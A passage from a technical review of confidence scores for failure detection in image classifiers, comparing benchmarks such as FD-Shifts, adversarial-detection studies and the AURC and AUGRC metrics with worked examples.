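| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Unseen classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 | 236 | 244 |
| Unseen classes from SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 | 485 | 494 |
| Unseen classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 | 228 | 234 |

The Mahalanobis score has a better AURC than the softmax baseline on TinyImageNet's unseen classes (222 versus 255, where lower is better). It does worse than the baseline on corrupted images (83.4 versus 69.0), and its AURC on unfamiliar subtypes is more than twice the baseline's. It also does worse on house numbers, which are unseen classes too. A paper that tested only on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet would present the Mahalanobis score as a clear improvement.

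No score from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the benchmark's realistic range of failures. The baseline, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on every in-distribution test and every covariate shift. The scores from OOD detection did best on unseen classes far from the training classes, but lost most of that advantage on nearer ones.

The learned confidence scores did not generalize well either. On tissue slides, the Deep Gamblers score beat the baseline in-distribution, with an AURC of 4.08 against 10.1 (lower is better), but did worse under the dataset's shift, with 218 against 143. Deep Gamblers also changes the classifier's accuracy, which affects AURC, but the failure AUROC, which measures only the ranking, reversed too. Deep Gamblers scored 92.6% against the baseline's 89.2% in-distribution, and 65.6% against 71.2% under the shift.

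FD-Shifts also tests what the entropy decomposition predicts. Expected entropy and mutual information come from the same dropout passes, so the predictions and errors are identical and only the ranking differs. Expected entropy generally did better on in-distribution tests, as predicted. Mutual information should have done better on unseen classes, but expected entropy had the lower AURC in 18 of the 22 comparisons there (eleven tests on two kinds of network), mutual information had the lower AURC in two, and two were ties. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that their experiments give no basis for telling the two uncertainties apart.

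Dropout may partly explain this. Dropout passes stay close to a single solution, so their predictions may differ too little on unseen classes. FD-Shifts did not include ensembles. The prediction did hold in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, but a developer can't assume it will hold for a new method.

### Errors on medical images

Testing on every kind of input would matter less if success on one kind carried over to others. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) checked this in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* for methods that already had a good record in OOD detection or calibration. They compared nine scores on six datasets, including deep ensembles, dropout, ConfidNet and several scores based on distances between features. The datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. To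 keep the comparison fair, they used the same architecture and the same dropout during training for all methods wherever they could.

None of the scores consistently beat the softmax baseline at detecting errors. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate, but they did not consistently rank the remaining errors better. TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It worked well on some datasets but fell far behind on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other architectures, leaving out the three scores that needed separate training, and again found that no score was consistently best.

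The medical study concludes that detecting errors on familiar inputs is a separate task that needs its own evaluation. The study did not measure OOD detection, so it can't show that any one network was good at one task and bad at the other. FD-Shifts does show this, because it tested the same scores on both tasks. One of the medical study's "in-domain" tests involves a covariate shift, since the colon images for training and testing came from different clinical centers.

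### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The case for specialized scores would be stronger if a method could measure one kind of uncertainty without the other. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this with nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Many methods produce a distribution of predictions, which can be turned into a single score in several ways, so the researchers tried up to fourteen for each method. On ImageNet, they started every method from the same pretrained network and trained it with five random seeds.

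On ImageNet, the two parts of the entropy decomposition had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that allow the split. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. The images with the highest uncertainty on one part were therefore mostly the same as on the other. Deep ensembles had the same problem, so dropout alone doesn't explain it.

Some correlation between the two parts is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a network therefore has less training data for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation to be at most 0.45 by comparing the networks' epistemic scores, from a different decomposition, with the disagreement among human annotators. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, so the dataset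 alone doesn't make the two parts strongly correlated.

Adding more epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower the high correlation on ordinary test images by much, which suggests that the correlation was not hiding a useful difference on strange images. The scores that worked best for OOD detection were often not the ones based on disagreement. The best of the twelve methods at OOD detection was the shallow ensemble, a shared network with several output layers. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the theoretically correct part of its entropy instead of its best score, the ensemble did no better than an ordinary classifier.

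They then tested which methods did best at each task on ImageNet.

| Task | What a good score does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | Separates corrupted images from clean ones | Mahalanobis best; the weakest method had an AUROC of 67.5% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Rises with disagreement among human annotators | Almost all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46; Mahalanobis had none |
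| Error detection | Ranks correct predictions above wrong ones | Most methods within 1.4 points of an ordinary classifier; evidential methods higher |
| Abstention | Keeps accuracy high as coverage changes | All methods except Mahalanobis above 91% on average |

The ranking of evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, depended heavily on the task. They were the best at telling errors from correct predictions, but their classifiers made more errors. Their advantage disappeared in the abstention task, which counts those extra errors.

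The Mahalanobis score is the best support for the argument for specialists, but it was the only method trained on corrupted images of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity. The test also used the outlier label, which treats every corrupted image as one to reject. The ordinary classifier still labelled more than half of these images correctly, so rejecting them all would discard more correct predictions than errors. The result shows that the score can detect a known kind of image damage, but not that it would catch the mistakes the damage causes. Its near-zero correlation with human disagreement suggests that it would miss mistakes on ambiguous images.

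Mucsányi and colleagues consider pairing a Mahalanobis score with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty a promising way to separate the two sources of uncertainty. They also note that their networks had converged on large datasets. Epistemic uncertainty would be larger with scarce training data, and perhaps easier to isolate. They point to a follow-up by de Jong and colleagues that trains on reduced data.

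### Can a classifier recognize a class it never learned?

Giving a specialist method credit for its own task assumes that the task is possible. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that detecting unseen classes often isn't possible. For example, their network could hardly tell dogs from cats because its training gave it no reason to learn the difference. Distance scores fail in such cases because the features resemble those from training. Softmax and logit scores fail too, because the network computes the logits from the same features.

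To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues took the features of networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to separate known from unseen classes, using labelled examples of both. This gave the classifier an unfair advantage over a real detector, which would have no examples of the unseen classes. It still could not clearly separate the harder unseen classes from the known ones. With the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect.

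They also found that distance scores use many features that don't help. Keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of unseen classes raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on other sets, so a developer who doesn't know which classes will turn up can't choose the right directions in advance. Adding an "everything else" class also helped with only some unseen classes. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "everything else", recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice.

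Li and colleagues go too far in calling the errors that remain with the linear classifier irreducible. Its boundary through feature space is flat, and a detector with a curved boundary might separate some of the classes that it can't. Many unseen classes are also easy to detect. In FD-Shifts, a small convolutional network trained on house numbers separated them from photographs of animals and objects with an AUROC of about 98%, using only its maximum logit. The argument shows that a classifier's training gives no guarantee for unseen classes, but how often detection fails depends on the classes and has to be measured.

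One argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unseen classes is that it shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unseen classes remain. In one experiment, a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, with uncertainty only in its last layer, got worse at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as training data were added, and its performance approached that of a single network. This setup favors the argument, because enough data can determine the weights of one small layer almost completely. In a large network, many different settings of the weights can fit the same training images yet give different predictions for an image from an unseen class, such as a meerkat, so these differences need not disappear with more data.

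Newer evidence gives some reason to doubt that it is large enough in practice. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on synthetic two-class data generated by a known process. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four deep-learning methods, which included an ensemble and dropout, consistently became more uncertain far from the training data. They used only three datasets and warn against generalizing from the results. Still, synthetic data of this kind are a useful first test for any score that its developers call epistemic, because we know exactly where the training data end.

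### Giving credit by error type

The two sides disagree more about what a poor result means than about testing. A fair rule is to test every method on every kind of error, report results by error type, and judge each claim by the results for the error type it concerns.

| Claim about a score | Results that decide it |
|---|---|
| It prevents undetected failures | All the error types that the classifier may meet in use |
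| It detects unseen classes | Several sets of near and far unseen classes, none of them used for tuning |
| It measures ambiguity | Agreement with the disagreement among human annotators |
| It separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty | Each part follows its own source and is largely unrelated to the other |

Under this rule, the Mahalanobis score in FD-Shifts gets credit for detecting the unseen classes from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but not those from house numbers. Its poor results on corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes refute any claim that it prevents failures in general, though not a claim about unseen classes. A hospital about to change its scanners would need to know about those results. The rule also applies to the entropy decomposition. If expected entropy detects unseen classes better than mutual information from the same networks, the formula for mutual information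 isn't enough to justify calling it a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Developers of a specialized score may reasonably reply that nobody would use it alone, but then the combination has to pass the same tests. When Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to the softmax baseline, the sum helped some networks detect images of textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. Combining detectors can also add false alarms. If two detectors each independently reject 5% of correct predictions, a system that rejects whatever either one flags will reject almost 10% of them.

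## How should deliberately manipulated inputs enter the comparison?

Adversarial inputs are the only error type in the comparison that depends on the defence under test, because an attacker can respond to a detector. Blur, by contrast, stays the same whether or not a hospital installs one. Someone who wants an ape photograph to pass as "bear" can find a version that fools the classifier, learn that the detector rejects it, and then look for a version that fools both. A set of adversarial images made before the detector existed therefore measures its resistance only to earlier attacks, and the detector may perform much worse against attacks designed to evade it.

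Researchers usually cap how much the attacker may change the original image. One common cap lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. Under such a cap, a benchmark can report three different results.

| Result | What the attacker does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of fixed attacks | Fools the classifier without considering the detector | The detector recognizes these particular attacks |
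| Detection under adaptive attack | Knows the detector and tries to fool both | This attacker could not get wrong labels accepted |
| Stability of the score | Keeps the predicted label and changes only its confidence score | The score still ranks correct predictions above wrong ones |

### Attacks that ignore the detector

When papers cover several error types, the attacks they test often don't target the confidence score. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a classifier's features and used the likelihood of a new image's features as its confidence score. Logit-based scores detected ordinary test errors well but were unreliable on images from two standard attacks. The Gaussian score detected those images with an AUROC between 76% and 100%, depending on the attack and the network, but neither attack was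 designed to fool it.

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, used four standard attacks, and their results show that a benchmark's scores can depend greatly on which attack it includes. The table gives some of their AUROCs, in percent, for the softmax baseline and outlier exposure, with CIFAR-10 as the training set.

| Inputs to detect | Softmax baseline | Outlier exposure |
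|---|---|---|
| In-distribution mistakes | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Corrupted images | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| House numbers | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| Attack 1 (FGSM) | 83.0 | 99.8 |
| Attack 2 (Carlini-Wagner) | 98.2 | 75.2 |
| All error types pooled | 92.5 | 87.1 |

Outlier exposure is 17 points ahead of the other method on one attack and 23 points behind it on the other. Its pooled result is lower than its result on any natural error type, so the attacks must have lowered it. The two methods used different networks, which may explain part of the difference between them.

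Gorbett and Blanchard's detector is a linear classifier trained on examples of all the error types. When they left the FGSM images out of its training data, its AUROC on those images fell from 99.9% to 82.2%. They expect that an attack on the features it uses would defeat it.

### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten recent detectors that had seemed able to tell adversarial images from natural ones. They used three attackers. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew its type and how its developers had trained it, and the third had full access to it. Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. The attacker with full access could evade all ten.

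One of the ten detectors used an uncertainty score, the variance across repeated dropout passes. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it, but one who knew about it evaded it 98% of the time. The score still offered some protection, because evading it took changes about five times as large, though people couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

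The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images in the first attempt at an adaptive attack. If testing had stopped there, the detector would have looked fairly robust. An adaptive test can prove that a detector is weak, but a detector may do well only because nobody has attacked it hard enough.

Another detector measured how close an image's features were to the training features of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals, even though the attack wasn't designed to fool the detector. We therefore can't assume that adversarial images are far from the training data, as distance-based detection requires.

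Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects only 1% of natural images. Two detectors that caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits had to reject 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

Some recent papers follow this approach. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) requires evidence for a detector to include results under both a standard and an adaptive attack. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector, and its evaluation includes an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector.

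### Why robust detection is a strong claim

Detecting a manipulated image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts and correctly labels an original photograph. Suppose also that it never accepts a wrong label for any version within a distance d of that photograph. Then the same system can be used to classify altered images within d/2, without rejecting any:

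1. Take the altered image and search everything within d/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts.
2. The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within that range.
3. Whatever image it finds is at most d/2 + d/2 = d from the original, so its accepted label is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a claim of robust detection at distance d should be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at distance d/2.

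Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then available. One of these was the Mahalanobis score, whose reported results on CIFAR-10 implied that it handled at least 81% of images correctly with changes of up to 20 steps out of 255. The best classifier handled 59% correctly with changes up to half that size. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

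The argument doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, since one of them could be a breakthrough. It also requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a patch on part of an image. But methods with mathematical guarantees fit the prediction well. One certified detector handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8 steps, and a certified classifier handled 39% at 4 steps.

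The argument also applies to the scores in this comparison, once each has a threshold. If the softmax baseline made an ordinary network robust at 8 steps, that network could be used to classify robustly at 4 steps. Ordinary training is not known to produce such networks, so poor results under adaptive attack may reflect the classifier's training more than the choice of score.

### Attacks on the confidence score alone

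An attacker can also make the uncertainty scores worse without changing any predicted label. In the six-image example used earlier to calculate the failure AUROC by hand, the four correct predictions scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the two wrong ones scored 0.90 and 0.55. If an attacker can move each score by 0.1, lowering the correct ones gives 0.88, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and raising the wrong ones gives nearly 1 and 0.65. Only three of the eight pairs are then in the right order, so the AUROC falls from 75% to 38%, worse than random, while the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

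Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) distinguish two such attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. The first raises confidence so that wrong predictions are accepted, and the second lowers it so that good predictions are sent to a person, wasting that person's time. They tested only the first kind, on dropout, deep ensembles and a distance-based method. On CIFAR-10, their attacks greatly reduced the measured uncertainty without reducing accuracy.

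Deep ensembles, often considered the best uncertainty method, were the least robust in these tests, and dropout was the most robust. The variance between predictions started at similar levels for both, but at the largest changes allowed, it was about a hundred times smaller for the ensemble. The smaller variance alone doesn't show that the ensemble ranks errors worse. In a more informative test, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10 with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and attacked the unfamiliar ones. As the changes grew, the methods began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. The ensembles had only five networks, and they suggest that larger ensembles might resist attacks better.

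The most thorough recent retest used models that answer questions about images rather than choosing from a fixed set of classes. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked seven confidence scores on four models and three benchmarks, while requiring every answer to stay the same. The median AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones fell from between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark, to 0.09 or lower in every case. After the attack, 83 of the 84 individual results were below 0.5.

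This attacker knew which answers were correct, which a real attacker usually wouldn't, so these figures are a worst case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who guessed which answers were correct from the model's original confidence. For the two scores they could test this way, the median AUROC still fell below 0.5 on every model and benchmark, to between 0.26 and 0.46. A separately trained model that checked the answers stayed reliable only until the attacker gained access to it.

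Attacks that don't target the score may do less damage to it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that language models' stated confidence changed less under attacks that left the answer unchanged than across all attacks. Results like these can't replace a test that targets the score.

A benchmark has to report stability together with ordinary performance, because a score that gives every input 0.5 is perfectly stable but useless. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained scores to resist their attack, the scores became more robust by losing the information that had made them useful.

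### Keeping adversarial results in their own column

If a benchmark gives credit separately for each error type, a method that never claimed robustness to attacks should keep its credit for detecting blur or unseen classes even if an attacker can defeat it. A developer's claim that a method prevents failures in general also covers attacks, at least for systems that attackers can reach. Someone choosing an uncertainty score for a public identity check needs the adversarial result whatever the developer claimed. If nobody has run the test, the table entry should be "not tested", since a zero would be unfair and leaving out the column would hide the gap.

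There are good reasons to leave deliberately manipulated inputs out of a general benchmark. Each uncertainty score needs an attack designed for it, and a score may rank higher only because its attack was weaker. Adversarial inputs also have no natural rate to use as a weight, because attackers decide how often to attack. Finally, if only trusted people handle a laboratory's images, the laboratory may have no use for results on manipulated inputs.

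Leaving manipulated inputs out is better than reporting fixed attacks alone as evidence of robustness. Reporting them in a separate column is better still, provided the benchmark specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge, the maximum size of the changes, and the effort put into the attack. The following invented example, with failure AUROCs in percent, shows how averaging that column with the others would undo the benefit.

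| Test | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution mistakes | 90 | 84 |
| Covariate shift | 86 | 80 |
| Unseen classes | 84 | 78 |
| Fixed attack | 60 | 98 |
| Adaptive attack | 20 | 18 |
| Average with the fixed attack only | 80 | 85 |
| Average with the adaptive attack only | 70 | 65 |

Score A is better on every natural error type, but score B has the better average when the fixed attack is included. A reader might choose B for its robustness, although an attacker who knows about B can defeat it as easily as A. Replacing the fixed attack with the adaptive one puts A ahead again, but A does much better than its average of 70 when there are no attackers and much worse when it is under attack.

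Averaging clean and attacked results can hide differences between real methods. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared ways of training classifiers to resist attacks. It reported results for clean, attacked and corrupted images separately, and also averaged the clean and attacked results. Its main measure was AUGRC, the rate of undetected failures among all inputs, averaged over all coverages, where lower is better. With one form of data augmentation, two of the training methods had nearly the same average, 7.83% for TRADES-EMFF and 7.72% for IKL-AT. But TRADES-EMFF was better on clean images (2.47% against 3.79%) and corrupted ones (4.60% against 6.17%), while IKL-AT was better under attack (11.64% against 13.18%). The attack was a strong, standard one aimed at the predicted label, so even the separate results for attacked images don't show how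 either method would do against an attack on its confidence score.

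## Which number should summarise a method that also changes the classifier?

A researcher can compute the softmax baseline and the maximum logit from the same trained network, so both scores have the same errors to detect. Many other methods also change the predicted labels, for example by averaging over dropout passes or an ensemble, or by training with a new loss such as the one in Deep Gamblers. Each of these methods is then tested on a different set of errors. Failure AUROC measures only how well a score ranks the errors of its own classifier, so a method can do well just because its classifier's mistakes are easy to detect.

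### A test set that moves with the method

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing three methods that give identical confidence scores but train different classifiers. The method with the best failure AUROC has the classifier that makes the most errors.

The six images used earlier to calculate the failure AUROC by hand show how this happens. The classifier was wrong about the images with scores of 0.90 and 0.55, and the failure AUROC was 75%. Suppose another training method leaves all six scores unchanged but makes the classifier also mislabel the bear that scored 0.65. With three right and three wrong predictions, eight of the nine pairs are now in the right order, so the failure AUROC rises to 89%. Yet at every threshold, the new classifier lets through at least as many errors as the old one.

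The AUPR for detecting errors has the same weakness. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still misclassifies most inputs. Reporting accuracy next to the ranking measure makes the effect visible, but readers still have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a point of AUROC.

ConfidNet is a real example. Its developers reported that it detected errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than the dropout softmax (the highest class probability after averaging many dropout passes). Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result in FD-Shifts, but they also measured accuracy and AURC. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100.

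| | ConfidNet | Dropout softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) | 72.7 | 67.0 |

For every 10,000 images, ConfidNet's classifier makes 2,670 errors and the dropout classifier makes 2,450. ConfidNet ranks its errors better, but not by enough to make up for the additional 220. ConfidNet only adds a score to a trained classifier, so it doesn't cause the extra errors. The dropout classifier is probably more accurate because averaging fifty passes corrects some of the mistakes of a single pass. The order also reverses on CIFAR-10, but both differences are tiny.

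The reversal is larger on tissue slides. ConfidNet has a higher failure AUROC than Deep Gamblers (95.6% against 92.6%), but Deep Gamblers has a more accurate classifier (96.3% against 94.0%) and a lower, and therefore better, AURC (4.08 against 5.04).

However, a measure that includes accuracy can make a confidence score look better when only the classifier has improved. On CIFAR-100, the same softmax baseline has an AURC of 70.2 with a convolutional network and 14.2 with a vision transformer. Most of the improvement comes from the transformer's higher accuracy (91.6% against 75.1%). Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the architecture and training procedure the same for all methods as far as possible, so that any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the method itself.

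### Two kinds of risk

Suppose a test set has N inputs. At a given threshold, the detector accepts n of them, and the classifier mislabels w of those n. All the measures in this section are calculated from N, n and w.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | n / N |
| Selective risk | w / n |
| Generalized risk | w / N, or selective risk × coverage |
| AURC | Area under the curve of selective risk against coverage |
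| Excess AURC | AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking with the same accuracy |
| AUGRC | Area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage |

Generalized risk is the chance that an input becomes an undetected failure, meaning that the classifier gets it wrong and the detector accepts it. The next table gives both kinds of risk for the original six images as the detector accepts one more image at a time.

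| Images accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 33% |

Averaging the six selective risks gives an AURC of 18.6%. For the AUGRC, we plot the generalized risks against coverage, starting from zero, and join the points with straight lines. The area under the curve is 11.1%.

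Selective risk can fall as the detector accepts more images, because correct predictions dilute the errors. Generalized risk can only rise or stay level.

### Calculating AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced AUGRC and showed that it depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC. The proof uses an integral, but counting pairs gives the same result.

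Sort the N inputs from most to least trusted, and let C be the number of correct predictions and W the number of wrong ones. Once the detector accepts a wrong prediction, that prediction adds 1/N to the generalized risk at every higher coverage. Its contribution to the area is therefore (k + ½)/N², where k is the number of inputs ranked below it and the ½ comes from the sloping line at the step where the detector accepts it. Adding up the contributions of all the wrong predictions takes three counts:

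1. Some of the inputs ranked below a wrong prediction are correct. Each of these is a pair in the wrong order, and there are (1 − failure AUROC) × C × W such pairs.
2. Other inputs ranked below it are also wrong. Every pair of wrong predictions counts once, which gives W(W − 1)/2.
3. The halves add up to W/2, which raises the second count to W²/2.

Dividing by N² and writing acc for the accuracy, C/N, gives:

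AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

For the six images, this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.333 + 0.333²/2, or 11.1%, which matches the area under the curve.

The formula also gives a probability. If we draw two test inputs at random and use the second's score as the threshold, AUGRC is the chance that the first is misclassified and the detector accepts it. The first term covers the case where the second input is classified correctly. The second term covers the case where both are misclassified, in which the first has an even chance of ranking higher. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that both inputs are misclassified, or that one is misclassified and ranks above a correctly classified one. That probability is twice the AUGRC because it counts both orders of the draw.

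With the formula, we can compare two invented methods that have different classifiers.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Failure AUROC | 90% | 93% |
| First term | 0.0056 | 0.0063 |
| Second term | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| AUGRC | 0.0074 | 0.0113 |

Method B ranks its errors better, but method A leaves fewer errors undetected. Averaged over all coverages, A misses 74 errors per 10,000 inputs, compared with 113 for B. B would need a failure AUROC of about 97.3% to match A.

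For ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, the first term is 21.7 and the second 35.6 (both multiplied by 1,000). For the dropout softmax, they are 23.1 and 30.0. Compared with the dropout softmax, ConfidNet's better ranking lowers its AUGRC by 1.4, but its lower accuracy raises it by 5.6. Traub and colleagues report AUGRCs of 57.5 and 53.1, almost exactly the sums of these terms. The same calculation works for older papers that report accuracy and failure AUROC on the same test set, though it is approximate if the results are averages over several training runs.

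The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, so a method can reduce it only by making the classifier more accurate. It can make up most of the total when a test set has many images from unseen classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with unseen classes from CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline has an AUGRC of 166, of which about 146 would remain with a perfect ranking. Only the other 20 or so depend on the ranking, so the differences between confidence scores look small next to the total.

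### How AURC weights confident errors

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure of failure detection. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, argued against AURC and set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds.

| Requirement | Examples of measures that fail it |
|---|---|
| It reflects both accuracy and ranking | Failure AUROC |
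| It improves when either one improves and the other stays the same | AURC, excess AURC |
| It judges a ranking by how many swaps it is from a perfect one | AURC, excess AURC |
| It works with any confidence score | Negative log-likelihood, Brier score |
| It works with other measures of error than right or wrong | Failure AUROC, negative log-likelihood |

The last requirement matters when some classes are rare or when a network labels every pixel of an image, because plain accuracy is a poor measure in those cases. Traub and colleagues find that AUGRC meets all five requirements.

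Their main objection to AURC is the weight it puts on confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derived this weight exactly in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If a share G of all inputs has lower confidence than an error, that error has a weight of −ln(1 − G) in AURC and G in AUGRC.

| Share of inputs ranked below the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
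|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The two weights are almost the same for errors near the bottom of the ranking. Near the top, the AURC weight grows without limit, because selective risk divides the errors by a very small number of accepted inputs. If the detector accepts only one input and the classifier mislabels it, the selective risk is 100%.

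Traub and colleagues use 20 invented predictions to show that this can reverse a comparison. An example with ten predictions shows the same reversal.

| Ranks of the errors (1 = most trusted) | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 30.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 14.9% | 10.0% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 25.9% | 16.5% |

The rankings with two errors have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The ranking with three errors has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than the ranking with errors at 1 and 10, yet its AURC is better.

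Excess AURC doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the same amount from the scores of two equally accurate classifiers and leaves the difference unchanged. It also fails at its original purpose, which was to measure ranking independently of accuracy. Random scores have an excess AURC of about 5.8% for a 94% accurate classifier but 9.5% for a 90% accurate one, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Subtracting the perfect-ranking term from AUGRC doesn't entirely remove the effect of accuracy either. It leaves 0.0056 for method A and 0.0063 for method B, which puts A ahead even though B ranks its errors better. Failure AUROC is still the better measure for comparing rankings alone.

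### What changed when the metric changed

To see whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice, Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores on six datasets, using convolutional networks. They ranked the scores by each metric, averaging the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets.

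Traub and colleagues examine CIFAR-10 most closely. Deep Gamblers had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than predictive entropy from dropout, but a worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and four of them ranked so high in confidence that they caused the first four peaks in its selective risk curve. The most confident errors of both methods included highly ambiguous or mislabelled images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC moved Deep Gamblers from eighth place to third and predictive entropy from fifth to seventh.

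An error on the most confidently classified of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images adds about 1.1 to the AURC (multiplied by 1,000), but only about 0.1 to the AUGRC on the same scale. In the original FD-Shifts results, the AURCs of the best and worst of the twelve scores on convolutional networks were only 1.16 apart. This is good evidence that a few images can have too much influence on AURC.

The change in rankings is weaker evidence than the count of five in six makes it seem. When Traub and colleagues ranked the methods on the original test sets, without resampling, the top three changed on only three of the six datasets. Some of the changes in rank also come from very small differences. On BREEDS, the dropout softmax fell from third place to seventh, but its AUGRC was 6.89 against 6.86 for the fourth-placed softmax baseline, a difference of three undetected failures per 100,000 inputs. Even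 on CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers was only slightly ahead of predictive entropy on AURC in the original FD-Shifts results, at 5.39 against 5.43.

The main conclusions of FD-Shifts also hold with the new measure. ConfidNet still does worse than the dropout softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and no score consistently beats the softmax baseline.

### Do confident errors deserve extra weight?

A defender of AURC can question the requirements. AURC always improves when a correct prediction swaps places with the wrong one ranked just above it, or when the classifier corrects an error without changing the ranking. It fails the second requirement only if we measure ranking quality by failure AUROC, which the third requirement more or less implies we should. Someone who thinks an error at the top of the ranking is much worse than one in the middle would reject the third requirement, and therefore much of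 the case against AURC.

A doctor may check a diagnosis less carefully when the system is very confident in it, so a confident error could do more harm. If a system accepts only the predictions it ranks as most confident, its results also depend entirely on those predictions.

But AURC's weights come from averaging over all coverages, not from an estimate of harm. That average includes coverages few users would choose, such as accepting one input in a thousand. Wrong labels in the test set make this worse. If a dataset labels a clear photograph of a bear as "ape", a good classifier will confidently answer "bear", and AURC will heavily penalize that correct answer. If confident errors do more harm in some application, it is better to estimate the additional harm and state it than to rely on AURC's weights.

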